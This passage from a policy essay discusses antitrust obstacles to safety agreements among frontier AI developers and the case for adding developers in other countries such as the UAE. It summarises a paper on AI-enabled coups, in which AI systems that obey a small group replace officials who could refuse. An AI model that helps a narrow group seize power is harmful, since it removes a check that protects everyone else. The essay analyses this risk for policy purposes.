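Data-centre owners may lose less from a limit on capability research, because a developer that cut back could use the spare chips to serve customers and would still need the buildings. A host could therefore support a limit and keep collecting rent, as long as weaker future models didn't reduce demand too much. No Gulf government appears to have made this argument yet.

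### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Developers that want to agree among themselves also have to consider antitrust law. American courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market as illegal whatever their purpose. For most other kinds of cooperation, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

A safety agreement could fall into either group. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to each other, pooling computing power for safety work, and setting technical standards. These are fairly easy to defend because they need not reduce what anyone sells. The paper also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. A court could see this as a restriction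 on output, since the companies would be agreeing to delay new products.

Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can prevent companies from cooperating usefully even when they would win in court. The US antitrust agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors stopped applying in 2024. That same year, Anthropic asked for guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety.

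In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, and American law gives companies broad protection when they jointly lobby the government. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say to each other.

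Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing and incident reports. A binding limit on speed would carry much less antitrust risk for companies if a government imposed it.

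The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some antitrust protection. Gan notes that courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting. This could help with the regular meetings that the White House Accord requires, which may otherwise raise antitrust concerns. The Act would be less useful for an agreement on how much research each company may do.

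A safety agreement works best if every frontier developer joins, but customers then have no other supplier, so a court has more reason to worry about competition. If one developer stays out, the legal risk may be lower, but the others will fear falling behind it. A new state-owned developer that refused to join could therefore make an agreement easier to defend in court but harder to maintain.

MGX could in theory act as a go-between for Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, since it owns shares in all three. This would not solve the legal problem, because American courts can treat competitors that coordinate through a shared investor or supplier as if they had dealt with each other directly.

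### The argument for more developers

An extra developer can complicate safety agreements, but having few developers is also dangerous. If one company has by far the best AI, its leaders or the government that controls it could gain enormous power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials while obeying a small group. The danger is greater if only that group has access to the best systems.

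A second developer with a model nearly as good would help everyone else defend themselves, for example by finding the software flaws that the first developer's model could exploit. It would also give customers and governments an alternative if the first developer abused its position. The White House has used a commercial version of this argument. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs".

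This benefit is largest when there are very few developers. A second developer ends a monopoly, while a seventh changes much less. A newcomer also has to stay close to the leader to provide it. If AI starts to improve much faster, a developer five months behind may be too weak to act as a check.

Today's six developers are all in the United States or China. A country that fears dependence on either would gain little from a seventh American company and more from one in Abu Dhabi, France or South Korea. A developer there could keep serving other countries if Washington cut off access again, as it did in June 2026, provided Washington didn't also control its chips.

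Ownership also affects how power is distributed. A state-owned developer in Abu Dhabi would spread power more evenly between countries but could concentrate it within the UAE, where the ruling family would control the government, the security services and a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues' warning about AI that obeys a small group applies directly here. An independent company in a country with courts and elections would pose less of that risk, even if a foreign wealth fund had paid for it.

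More developers could also give more states a say in the rules. Schwab and colleagues point out that governments without a frontier developer have to regulate models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. International talks do not always give these governments a say either. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but none was in Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia.

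A government with its own developer would be hard to leave out of a safety agreement, because the agreement would fail without it. But it might use that position to demand weaker limits so that its developer could catch up. States could gain some influence without this conflict of interest by supplying inspectors or by requiring the data centres they host to admit inspectors. An agreement could also give countries without a developer a vote on its rules, since a catastrophe would affect them too.
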